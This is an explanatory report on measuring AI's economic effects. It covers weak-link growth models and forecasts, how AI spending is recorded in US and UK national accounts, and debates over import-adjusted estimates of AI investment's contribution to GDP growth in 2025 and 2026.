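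Y = [(1 − s) × (X/(1 − s))^(−r)]^(−1/r)

Y = X × (1 − s)^(−1 − 1/r)

Y = X × (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The last step uses 1/r = σ/(1 − σ), so 1 + 1/r = 1/(1 − σ). If some tasks are more important than others, the formula still holds with s as the automated tasks' share of total costs.

For s = 0.5 and σ near 0, output per unit of the remaining inputs rises by a factor of 0.5^(−1) = 2. For example, if machines do all the cooking for free in a restaurant with five cooks and five waiters, the cooks can wait tables too, and the restaurant can serve at most twice as many meals, because every meal still needs a waiter. For σ = 0.5, the factor is 0.5^(−2) = 4, because the restaurant can partly make up for scarce service with more lavish food.

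| Share of costs that becomes free | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

These are one-off increases in the level of output, so their effect on annual growth depends on how long they take. A fourfold rise over 10 years adds about 15% a year, but over 30 years it adds less than 5%. To produce 10% annual growth on its own, it would have to happen within about 14.5 years. A hundredfold rise would produce 30% annual growth if it happened within about 17.5 years.

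The formula also assumes that the automated tasks cost nothing, which overstates AI's effect on output. Erdil and Besiroglu, who derive the same result in different notation, point out that if AI increased the input to every task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even under full automation.

Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ from a study of how easily capital replaces labour in the US. At 0.87, making half of all tasks free would multiply output by about 200. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3. They argue that estimates of substitution between capital and labour, many of which fall between 0.3 and 0.7, are an upper limit for σ because they include the effect of companies moving tasks from people to machines.

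Separate evidence from computers makes the low values of σ more believable, though computers did a limited range of tasks. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that spending on it shrank as a share of income, as it should if σ is below 1.

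Weak links are a strong objection to explosive growth from AI that does half or even 90% of all work slowly, but not to growth from AI that can do everything, because the factor in the formula has no upper limit as s approaches 1. Restrepo reaches a similar result with a model in which companies eventually automate every task that is essential for growth. Output then grows in line with computing power, even if people keep some inessential work. The dispute is therefore mainly about how long the last essential tasks will take to automate.

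### Forecasts of growth

Jones and Tonetti tried to determine the timing from historical data. They estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They then simulated a future in which automation helps produce ideas, which lead to more automation.

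If AI continues the pattern of the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth becomes explosive, but income does not become infinite until around 2060. Both results are provisional. One of the measurements is "heroic", in the paper's own word, because it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year.

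In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor says growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest of Jones's scenarios, but expects at least 30% by then, mostly from automation arriving sooner than Jones assumes. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to weak links.

| Forecast | What it assumes | Growth |
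|---|---|---|
| Hanson (2001) | Machines come to do most jobs | From 4.3% to about 40% a year |
| Davidson (2021) | Sufficiently advanced AI arrives this century | 30% chance of growth above 30% a year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Nothing; includes the chance that AI never automates most work | About even odds of growth above 30% a year by 2100 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | AI continues past automation | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
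| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | The whole economy improves like the computer industry | Unlimited around 2060 |
| Bayesian Investor | Most automation comes early | At least 30% a year by 2040 |

Erdil and Besiroglu are more optimistic than Davidson by a wider margin than the table suggests. They give even odds that the technology will both arrive and lead to explosive growth, so their odds of explosive growth given the technology must be higher than even. Epoch AI, the research group where both worked, later built the same reasoning into a simulation called GATE, in which investors decide how much computing to buy as automation spreads.

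Growth definitions give a late signal even if the optimists are right about where AI leads. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, growth explodes only once AI has automated the last weak links. In their slow case, AI could take over many jobs by 2075 while growth stayed at a rate that would seem ordinary today. Imas expects wages to react before employment or industry structure, so a government waiting for 10% growth might see workers' pay change long before growth reached that rate.

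## How AI enters the national accounts

The US national accounts have no line for AI, so they don't directly show how much of GDP growth comes from it. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) therefore estimates AI's effects indirectly.

Most of the difficulty comes from how statisticians classify production. BEA calculates each industry's GDP from its supply and use tables, which show what every industry makes and who buys it. The tables have thousands of product categories, but the detail is uneven. For example, powered circular saw blades for woodworking have three categories, while all engineering services share one (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak 2025, *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*). No category covers AI alone. BEA counts companies that make AI models as part of the software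 industry, although Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that these companies now produce a noticeable fraction of the industry's output.

Company accounts don't fill the gap. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 65% of the world's cloud-computing market. They don't publish a split between AI and older services such as web hosting, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026).

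Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, who all work at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), regard AI as an ingredient of software, research and chips rather than a type of asset in its own right, so in their view the accounts already include most spending on AI under those headings.

### Where each payment goes

GDP counts final purchases but not intermediate inputs, so how a payment for AI is recorded depends on who makes it and why. Most of the entries below follow Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy, who traced the main flows through the US accounts.

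| Payment | Place in the accounts | Adds directly to GDP? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre building | Investment in structures | Yes |
| Servers, including their AI chips | Investment in computers | Yes, minus imports |
| Electricity for a data centre | Intermediate input | No |
| Training a model | Investment in research or software | Yes |
| A household's chatbot subscription | Consumption | Yes |
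| A government department running models on a company's cloud | Government spending | Yes |
| A foreign firm's use of a US data centre | Exports of computer services | Yes |
| A business subscription | Intermediate input | No |
| A free chatbot | No sale to record | No |

A chip is an intermediate input when a manufacturer builds it into a server. When a data centre buys the finished server, its full price counts as investment. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may misclassify some AI servers as intermediate inputs, which would leave that investment out of GDP.

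Model training can enter GDP as investment, because BEA treats research and software that a company writes for its own use as investment. Nobody sells the new model at this stage, so its recorded value is roughly what it cost to make. If a lab spends $70 million on rented computing and $30 million on researchers to train a model, investment rises by $100 million. The computing counts only if the lab records it as research. Computing used to answer customers' questions is an intermediate input rather than investment.

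AI production can also appear in industries that have little to do with AI. In one example from Highfill and colleagues, a telecommunications company pays a software contractor $100 for an AI customer-service program. GDP rises by $100, most of it in the contractor's industry. If the telecommunications company develops the program itself, GDP still rises by $100, but all of it appears in telecommunications, with half recorded as research and half as software.

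When a chatbot is free, the accounts have no purchase to record. If a company spends $1 million on electricity to serve free users, the power company and its suppliers add $1 million of value, but the AI company's value added is $1 million lower, so GDP stays the same. BEA's *Research Spotlights* acknowledges that the accounts do not record free services consistently.

GDP includes a server when its owner buys it because, unlike a baker's flour, the server lasts for years. GDP later includes the services the server produces, with no deduction for wear. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million to install, including the building and power equipment. Cloud companies charge $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for one, and running it costs about $0.2 million. If households and foreign customers bought all of its services, the rack could add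 more to GDP in a year than it cost to install.

On this basis, Carpinelli and colleagues expect AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment in data centres has. Because few firms outside the AI industry were using AI yet, they assume that final users buy a large share of the services, but they have no data on the split. The assumption seems doubtful, because their paper lists sales to companies through programming interfaces as one of AI labs' two main sources of revenue, and final users' share will probably shrink as more firms adopt AI.

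### A law firm buys $10 of AI

Suppose a law firm does $100 of work for households, such as wills and divorces. It spends $20 on rent, power and other inputs, so its value added is $80, and the firm and its suppliers together add $100 to GDP. The firm's staff work eight hours and its suppliers' staff work two, so value added per hour is $10 for both.

The law firm then buys $10 of AI service from a company that needs almost no labour or other inputs to provide it. The effect on GDP depends on what the law firm does next.

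| | Clients pay | Law firm's value added | AI company's value added | Other suppliers' value added | GDP in current dollars | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $80 | $0 | $20 | $100 | $100 |
| Same work, same fee | $100 | $70 | $10 | $20 | $100 | $100 |
| Same work, higher fee | $110 | $80 | $10 | $20 | $110 | $100 |
| Same work, lower fee | $90 | $60 | $10 | $20 | $90 | $100 |
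| 10% more work, same prices | $110 | $80 | $10 | $20 | $110 | $110 |

If the fee stays the same, the AI company gains what the law firm loses. If the firm passes on the cost, GDP in current dollars rises by 10%, but so does the price of legal work, so real GDP does not change. If the firm lowers its fee, GDP in current dollars falls and real GDP again does not change. Clients then have $10 to spend on something else, which would raise real GDP if other businesses produced more to meet the demand. Extra legal work raises real GDP directly.

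To measure real output, statisticians need to know whether a higher fee pays for better work. If AI improves a firm's advice and the firm charges more for it, but statisticians treat the whole fee increase as inflation, real GDP will not include the improvement.

Measured productivity also depends on hours. Statisticians calculate the firm's real value added by removing price changes from its sales and purchases. In all three cases where the work is the same, real value added falls from $80 to $70, whatever the clients pay. If the staff still work eight hours, the firm's real value added per hour falls from $10 to $8.75, but the combined figure for everyone involved stays at $10.

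If the AI instead lets the firm's staff finish the same work in six hours, the firm's figure rises to about $11.67 an hour. The combined figure rises by 25%, to $12.50 an hour, because the same $100 of output now takes eight hours instead of ten. Real GDP stays the same unless someone uses the two spare hours to produce something.

AI's contribution is hardest to find in industry statistics in the case with more work. Combined productivity rises by 10%, but the law firm's stays at $10 an hour because its extra $10 of sales only covers the AI bill. An economist who looked only at legal services would conclude that AI had no effect. The firm's productivity would rise only if the extra work were worth more than the AI bill.

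If the clients were businesses, the legal fee would also be an intermediate input, and any gain from AI would reach GDP only through the goods and services the clients sold.

Highfill and colleagues give a similar example, in which a software designer pays $25 for an AI code generator and sells a program for $100. The AI company's value added is $25 and the designer's is $75. They note that valuing AI's contribution at $25 leaves out any time the tool saved. That saving should show up in the designer's profit, where nobody can separate it from other sources of profit.

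In this example, the $25 pays for three months' use of the tool. In national accounting, an asset is something a producer uses for more than a year. If the designer had paid the same $25 for a five-year licence, the licence would count as investment and GDP would be $125, even though the designer would have the same tool and sell the same program.

### BEA's proposed satellite account

A satellite account brings together the data on an activity that is spread across the standard industry categories. BEA already has satellite accounts for tourism, outdoor recreation, the marine economy and the digital economy. The marine economy made up 1.8% of GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10%. The accounts may overlap. Software, for example, could belong to both the digital economy account and an AI account, so adding their percentages would count it twice.

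Highfill and colleagues describe three steps for building an AI account. The Bureau of Economic Analysis would choose the relevant product categories, estimate how much of each is AI, and use the supply and use tables to calculate the associated value added and jobs. Suppose a software category has $400 billion in sales, and outside data suggest that 10% of those sales are AI. The account would include $40 billion in sales. If value added is 70% of sales in that industry, AI software contributes $28 billion to GDP. If the AI share were actually 20%, the contribution would be $56 billion, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the outside data.

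Their suggested account would cover the making of chips, software, computer and data services, and research. None has an adequate source.

| Activity | Possible source | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trade statistics | Categories mix AI chips with other chips |
| | A private company's data on AI hardware sales | BEA would have to pay for it |
| | Chipmakers' financial reports | May not separate US from foreign production |
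| Software and computer services | Jobs data for occupations such as data scientist | These people also do work unrelated to AI |
| Research | National Science Foundation survey | Has not asked about AI consistently since 2019 |
| | Federal agencies' budget documents | Hard to combine without missing spending |
| All of these | Existing price indexes | Government agencies collect no prices specifically for AI products |

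BEA would also have to decide what counts as AI, and the wording can change the answer a lot. Goldschlag gives an example in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. The Census Bureau had been asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services. In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the share saying yes rose from 10% to 17%.

The largest open question about scope is whether to include the construction of data centres. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, April 2026) still left it open. There is a reasonable case for including construction, because demand for AI services has driven the recent surge in building. But data centres also run older services such as web hosting, so BEA would have to estimate how much of the construction was for AI. Including it could also make the "AI economy" grow quickly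 during a building boom, even if AI companies sold no more services than before.

An official account would need staff, purchased data and usually money from Congress. Highfill and colleagues say a new account often takes years.

### The promised statistics

BEA seems to have moved faster than that. In June 2026 its director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year, covering data centre construction, algorithm development, energy use and other activities. The list suggests that BEA has decided to include construction. It also includes energy, which was not among the main activities in the earlier proposal.

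On 29 September President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and BEA now refers to the "SI economy". The new name doesn't indicate that BEA will measure anything more advanced than the AI it described in June.

As of late November, there was no official figure for the size of the US AI economy. BEA still described the statistics as planned for 2026, and no such release had appeared among its announcements. The early September version of BEA's *Release Schedule* listed releases up to 23 December but none on the AI economy, though the agency might publish experimental work outside the schedule.

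### The UK account and the new international rules

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is developing a similar account, called a thematic account. The ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised on 21 September 2026, explains that the account will follow the core principles of the national accounts. The ONS has chosen the product categories it considers relevant to AI, but still has to resolve problems of definition and data.

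National accountants also have to deal with residency and economic ownership, which matter more for a country that buys much of its AI from abroad. If a British firm subscribes to an American company's chatbot, the payment is mostly an import, and only the work that the American company does in Britain adds to UK GDP. The economic owner of an asset, such as a trained model, is the part of a multinational that bears the asset's risks and receives the income from it. A company can move that ownership between countries without moving any staff or machines. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinationals had shifted intellectual property there.

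Countries base their accounts on the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international set of rules. The 2008 version does not mention AI, though it treats software and research as assets. The UN Statistical Commission unanimously adopted a new version in March 2025, according to Finance Middle East's *New global economic measurement standards expand to cover AI*.

The new SNA reports AI separately within computer software and gives data and databases their own category, according to the IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. Statisticians use market prices to value the assets a company buys and production costs to value those it makes for itself. Valuing by cost is practical but crude. If two labs each spend $100 million on a model and one model turns out to be useless, each model still adds $100 million to investment.

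Reporting AI software separately does not by itself change GDP, which already includes it as software. Counting data as an asset raises GDP. The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* lists software, databases and research as already in the national accounts, but not raw data. If a shop spends $5 million a year recording its customers' purchases in a form that helps it decide what to stock, the old rules treat this as a running cost. The new rules treat it as investment, which makes GDP about $5 million higher. According to the United Nations, data must be digital and bring an economic benefit in production to count.

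BEA has not yet made this change. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) estimates that counting the data organisations produce for themselves would raise the contribution of IT-related capital to US growth between 2002 and 2024 by about a third.

### A supplementary account or a different GDP

A thematic account that follows the existing rules can show how much of GDP comes from making AI, but it cannot include anything those rules leave out. If a law firm spends $50,000 retraining its staff to use AI, the thematic account would record the money as a running cost, just as the main accounts do.

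Brookings' *Counting AI*, an agenda by the economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, argues that the national accounts miss a great deal of investment in AI because it is recorded as a cost. This investment includes building models, collecting data, writing libraries of prompts and reorganising work around AI. As a result, productivity looks low while companies are making these investments and unusually high once the investments raise output. Growth accounting then credits some of the gain to total factor productivity instead of capital.

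The argument that GDP misses AI-related investment is strongest for worker training and reorganisation. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) already treats research and software that firms produce for themselves as investment, so GDP includes at least some model-building. The new System of National Accounts (SNA) would also count data as investment.

Changing the main accounts also causes problems. If BEA reclassified $100 billion of running costs as investment, GDP would rise by $100 billion even though nobody had produced anything new. BEA would have to revise past years to keep growth rates comparable, and other countries would have to make the same change for comparisons between countries to make sense. The 2025 SNA came 17 years after the 2008 SNA. An experimental account can use doubtful methods without affecting the GDP figures that governments use to forecast tax receipts.

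Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) goes further than a thematic account by estimating an "AI GDP", which treats the AI sector as though it were a separate country. According to Exame's *O PIB da IA* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to start work on AI satellite accounts now.

The Brookings agenda recommends both approaches. In the main accounts, it proposes separate figures for AI investment and for the AI services that each industry buys. It would use satellite accounts for unpaid work at home, and it cites the economist Diane Coyle's criticism that existing household accounts value chores by the hours people spend on them. If a robot takes over an hour of cleaning valued at $20, recorded household production falls by $20 even though the house is just as clean.

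Coyle was disappointed by the new SNA and called the change "very incremental" in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle*. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) focus more on what data statisticians collect than on which account AI belongs in. They want detailed statistics on tasks and outcomes, because AI changes how people work and how good the results are. They leave the valuation of AI as an asset to a separate project. For the law firm, the accounts record fees, purchases and hours, but not whether drafting now takes half as long or clients win more often. A satellite account or a wider definition of investment would not supply that information.

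Corrado (2025), in *Review of "Making AI Count"*, supports counting data as an asset but also wants statistics by business function, such as legal work or accounting. Industry statistics classify a company by what it sells, so if a carmaker's lawyers save time with AI, the gain is recorded under car manufacturing, not legal work.

A satellite account is the more practical place to start, since BEA can revise or abandon it without changing GDP. BEA would still need to know who buys AI and for what purpose. Brookings suggests that AI companies report how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) their customers use, grouped by industry. Such reporting could be quick and would help separate household from business use. But tokens measure volume, so a long, useless answer would count for more than a short, valuable one.

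The 2025 edition of the Census Bureau's main annual business survey is due to ask firms in many industries how much they spend on AI, which is close to the figure missing from the estimates by Carpinelli and colleagues. But in mid-2026 the survey's latest available results were for 2023, and at that pace the 2025 answers will arrive in about 2028.

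## AI investment and the import adjustment

BEA has not yet published its promised statistics on the AI economy, so economists estimate AI's contribution to growth from existing investment and trade figures. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in computers, related equipment and software. Figures from Carpinelli and colleagues for the same period imply a little over a quarter. A similar calculation for some later quarters gives almost no contribution. Most of these estimates use the same BEA data and differ mainly in how they treat imports.

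### $100 of servers

Suppose a US company buys $100 of servers, including $70 of hardware made abroad. Households also buy $30 of imported laptops, and GDP rises by $100 that quarter. The servers account for $30 of the increase and the laptops for none, because subtracting imports cancels the $70 of investment and $30 of consumption spent on foreign goods.

| Method | Calculation | AI's contribution | Share of growth |
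|---|---|---|---|
| Investment only | $100 | $100 | 100% |
| Investment minus imported servers | $100 − $70 | $30 | 30% |
| Investment minus all imported computers | $100 − $100 | $0 | 0% |
| Imports only | −$70 | −$70 | −70% |

The 30% figure is right, but economists can't calculate it directly, because the trade figures in the national accounts don't show whether a business or a household bought an imported computer. Subtracting all imported computers also subtracts the laptops that households bought, without counting what the households spent on them.

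Newspapers do print figures like the one in the last row. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reports an estimate by analysts at the firm Euler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concludes that AI investment is holding growth back. But the estimate leaves out the investment that those imports were part of. If the company in the example had not bought its servers, GDP would have been $30 lower, not $70 higher.

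The $30 may be too low. Suppose $20 of the $70 goes to Nvidia for designing the chips in California. That $20 is American production and should be counted as an export, which would raise the total to $50. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may not fully record such income.

Timing can also distort the result. If a distributor imports the servers in September and the data centre buys them in October, GDP is still correct in both quarters because it includes the change in unsold stocks. An economist who leaves out that change and only subtracts AI imports from AI investment would get −$70 in the third quarter and +$100 in the fourth.

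### The 2025 dispute

Furman's 92% came from the first method. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* that investment in information processing equipment and software was only 4% of GDP, but that without it the economy would have grown 0.1% at an annual rate. Renaissance Macro Research estimated that the data centre buildout had contributed more to growth so far that year than consumer spending, and Morgan Stanley estimated that data centre spending added about one percentage point to growth.

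Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports of computers and related equipment from the same kind of investment.

| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computer investment, annual rate | 104% | 62% | 46% |
| Growth in computer imports | 236% | 47% | 24% |
| Tech investment's contribution after imports, points | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Consumer spending's contribution, points | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
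| GDP growth as then estimated | −0.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% |

Before imports are subtracted, AI investment contributed more than one percentage point to first-quarter growth. Carpinelli and colleagues put its net contribution at about 20% of growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures imply closer to 15%. They still call it spectacular for a category that makes up about 4% of the economy. Consumer spending remained the main source of growth.

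The first quarter shows why shares of growth can mislead. GDP fell, so tech investment's share of growth was minus 50% even though its contribution was positive. When growth is close to zero, almost any component's contribution can be several times total growth.

Slashdot's *AI's Economic Boost Isn't Showing Up in US GDP, Goldman Says* summarises an even lower estimate, from September 2025. Goldman Sachs analysts calculated that AI had raised real US activity by about $160 billion since 2022, or 0.7% of GDP, but that official GDP included only about $45 billion of this, or 0.2%. The recorded 0.2% amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year over nearly three years. The dispute was therefore about both imports and whether the official figures were complete.

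AI investment kept growing, with three large technology companies spending $78 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, almost double the figure for a year earlier (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026), from the St. Louis Fed, found that AI contributed significantly to GDP growth over the first nine months of the year. Its measure included information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data centre construction (Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railroad, highway or telecoms booms took (Brookings, 2026, *The $10 trillion question*). Even a boom of that size would add little to US production if most of the equipment were still imported.

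### What the servers earn later

The import adjustment applies when a server is imported. The revenue it generates afterwards mostly reflects domestic production, so Carpinelli and colleagues expect AI services to become as important to GDP as the investment. As evidence of demand, they cite the combined revenue of the three largest cloud companies, which had reached about $350 billion over four quarters and was growing by well over 20% a year. US exports of computer services were running at $82 billion a year, up 11%. Neither figure isolates AI, and they think conventional services probably still bring in most of the cloud revenue.

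They also calculated the technology sector's contribution from value added, which includes service sales as well as equipment manufacturing. It came to 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in that half-year. The industries they had to use include a lot of ordinary IT work, so 40% probably overstates AI's share.

If households and foreign customers pay a steady $80 a year for the output of the $100 of servers, that income adds to GDP growth only in the year it begins, though it keeps GDP higher afterward. When the servers become obsolete, the company has to import new ones.

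### The Federal Reserve note

In July 2026 three economists at the Federal Reserve Board published a method that others can update each quarter. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and related equipment, then adjust for net exports of computers and parts. They calculate each category's contribution to annualised growth as:

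contribution = S₀ × 4g + S₁ × (A − 4G)

S₀ and S₁ are the category's shares of current-dollar GDP in the previous and current quarters. The category's real growth during the quarter is g, and real GDP growth during the quarter is G. A is GDP growth at a compound annual rate.

If computers are 1% of GDP and investment in them grows 10% in a quarter, the first term is 0.01 × 4 × 10, or 0.4 points. The second term accounts for compounding. GDP growth of 0.52% in a quarter is 2.10% at an annual rate, but four times 0.52 is 2.08. The formula divides the remaining 0.02 points among the categories by size, so computers get 0.0002 points. In practice, the first term makes up almost all of the contribution.

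Spending contributes to GDP growth only while it rises. If companies bought as many servers this quarter as last, the contribution would be zero, even at a record level of spending.

For trade, Soto and colleagues face the laptop problem. They reduce the weight on computer imports using a ratio from overall trade:

weight = capital goods imports ÷ (capital goods imports + consumer goods imports)

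They do the same for exports. Capital goods are goods, such as machinery, that businesses use in production, and both totals exclude cars. Total computer imports in the example were $100, so a weight of 0.7 would subtract $70, which happens to be correct. A weight of 0.6 would subtract only $60, making AI's contribution $40.

The ratio describes imports in general, though, and servers probably make up a growing part of computer imports. If so, the weight is too low and the method subtracts too little. The method also leaves out separately imported semiconductors, as well as networking and cooling equipment.

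Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* gives the resulting numbers for two quarters:

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, points | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports, points | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Net contribution, points | 0.14 | 0.73 |

The first-quarter investment figure is the sum of the net contribution and the drag from trade. GDP grew 2.1% in that quarter, as then estimated, so AI accounted for 56% of growth before subtracting imports and 35% after. The result is sensitive to the weight. If the weight was 0.6, for example, removing it would raise the drag from trade to 0.75 points and lower the net contribution to about 0.43 points, or 20% of growth.

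BEA now estimates that GDP grew only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. A contribution of 0.75 percentage points from AI investment would be nearly four times that, mainly because the rest of the economy was weak.

Soto and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. There is no agreed way to identify AI investment, so they use broad categories, including power facilities, which cover electrical work for factories unrelated to AI. They leave out communications equipment, which includes networks inside data centres but also broadcasting equipment. The method also ignores any effect of AI on productivity.

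Software, one of the two largest contributors in their series, has a similar problem. Companies were investing more in software every year long before ChatGPT, and the method counts all of that growth as AI buildout. Soto and colleagues mention the alternative of extending the pre-2023 trend and counting only spending above it. That works less well as time passes, because other things also push spending away from its old trend.

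AI investment is also hard to measure from company accounts, because capital spending by the big cloud firms includes work unrelated to AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment.

CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reports that Federal Reserve researchers put AI-related spending at roughly 20% of GDP over a year. This is presumably an error for 20% of GDP growth, since spending on data centres and their equipment is only about 2.5% of GDP.

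### The third quarter of 2026

When BEA revised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3% in November, it also raised its figures for most of the main categories of private spending.

| Annual rate of growth | October estimate | November estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Consumer spending | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Business spending on equipment | 20.9% | 21.8% |
| Private domestic demand | 4.9% | 5.8% |

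The equipment and consumer figures come from The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). Private domestic demand is consumer spending plus fixed investment. It grew faster than GDP partly because it includes purchases of imported goods. In the October figures, investment rose 37.4% in information processing equipment and 9.6% in software, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

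Most of the spending in this equipment boom seems to have gone to foreign suppliers. In October, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) described AI's investment contribution as large but its net contribution as more modest. A month later, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors. BEA had revised both upwards, and the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment's positive contribution to growth and imports' negative contribution roughly cancelled out.

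Chinn's calculation probably understates the AI buildout. It omits data centre construction, which is mostly domestic, and as described it subtracts all imported computers and chips, including those that went into consumer products. It also omits inventories, which rose sharply that quarter and may have included imported hardware awaiting installation. On the other hand, it counts all software investment as AI. BEA revised its estimate of software investment mainly because of new price data, and its next estimate, due on 23 December, could change the figure again.

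Estimates over longer periods are steadier. Wells Fargo estimated that AI spending, after imports, accounted for about a quarter of growth over the year to spring 2026, according to Marketplace's *Second quarter GDP growth is brought to you by the letters* (2026). Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and expects about the same for 2026, according to CBS News. A range of 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points a year seems reasonable for the buildout's accounting contribution after imports, though single quarters sometimes fall well outside it.

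### What would have happened without the boom

AI's contribution to growth, like that of any component of GDP, does not show how fast the economy would have grown without it. Furman made this point when he published the 92% figure. He wrote that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of what AI contributed.

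A year later, Furman (2026) returned to the question in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, using FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the US economy. He simulated how the economy would differ without the spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and he assumed that 75% of it went on imports.

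By that quarter, the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. The GDP gain is close to the one-fourth of the extra spending that went to domestic production, so in the model, higher interest rates seem to roughly offset the additional demand from people who earn money from the buildout.

This 0.3% is the difference in the level of GDP after more than two years, or little more than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. It is lower than most of the accounting estimates, partly because Furman counted only spending above trend and left out software. The simulation also ignores any productivity gains from AI.

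When share prices rise, shareholders feel richer and spend more, which economists call the wealth effect. Furman estimates that AI-related stock market gains have had about as much effect as the buildout, and that together they have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. For example, if households spend an extra 3 cents a year for each dollar of gains, a $4 trillion gain adds $120 billion of spending. That is nearly 0.4% of GDP, before allowing for imports and higher interest rates.

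It is hard to tell how much of the stock market's rise to attribute to AI. Furman notes that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch, but some of them would surely have grown without AI.

In The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, the economist Dean Baker infers that richer households are spending their stock gains. Total wages rose only 0.6% after inflation over the past year, too little to support consumption growing at 3.8%. The inference is plausible but indirect, because households are also saving less, and some of them may be struggling with higher prices.

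The crowding-out argument is that AI takes resources from other investment. It could do this by raising interest rates. Baker reports a common view that AI spending caused most of the roughly one-point rise in the ten-year Treasury rate over the past year, but suspects that investors may instead expect the Fed to keep its own rate higher. Baker thinks direct competition for resources matters more. Builders in some parts of the country can't find construction workers, and demand from data centres has pushed up computer prices.

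Furman's figures are consistent with this. Private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction other than housing, data centres and power fell 13% after adjusting for costs, and factory building fell 22%. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters.

Some of these declines may have had causes other than AI. Inflation was above the Fed's target, which would have kept mortgage rates high anyway, and factory construction had been unusually strong after the government began subsidising it in 2022. But crowding out is more likely than usual because the Fed thinks the economy is at full employment, so workers building data centres mostly have to come from other jobs.

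The Richmond Fed describes a slower kind of crowding out, which quarterly GDP cannot show. It cites a 2025 study that found young AI researchers were leaving top universities for company laboratories, where they produced less novel work.

In Furman's model, if the boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter point in the year after, which would not be a recession. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take only about 0.1 points off growth, and expects weaker consumption to reduce growth more. AI stocks had begun to fall by late November.

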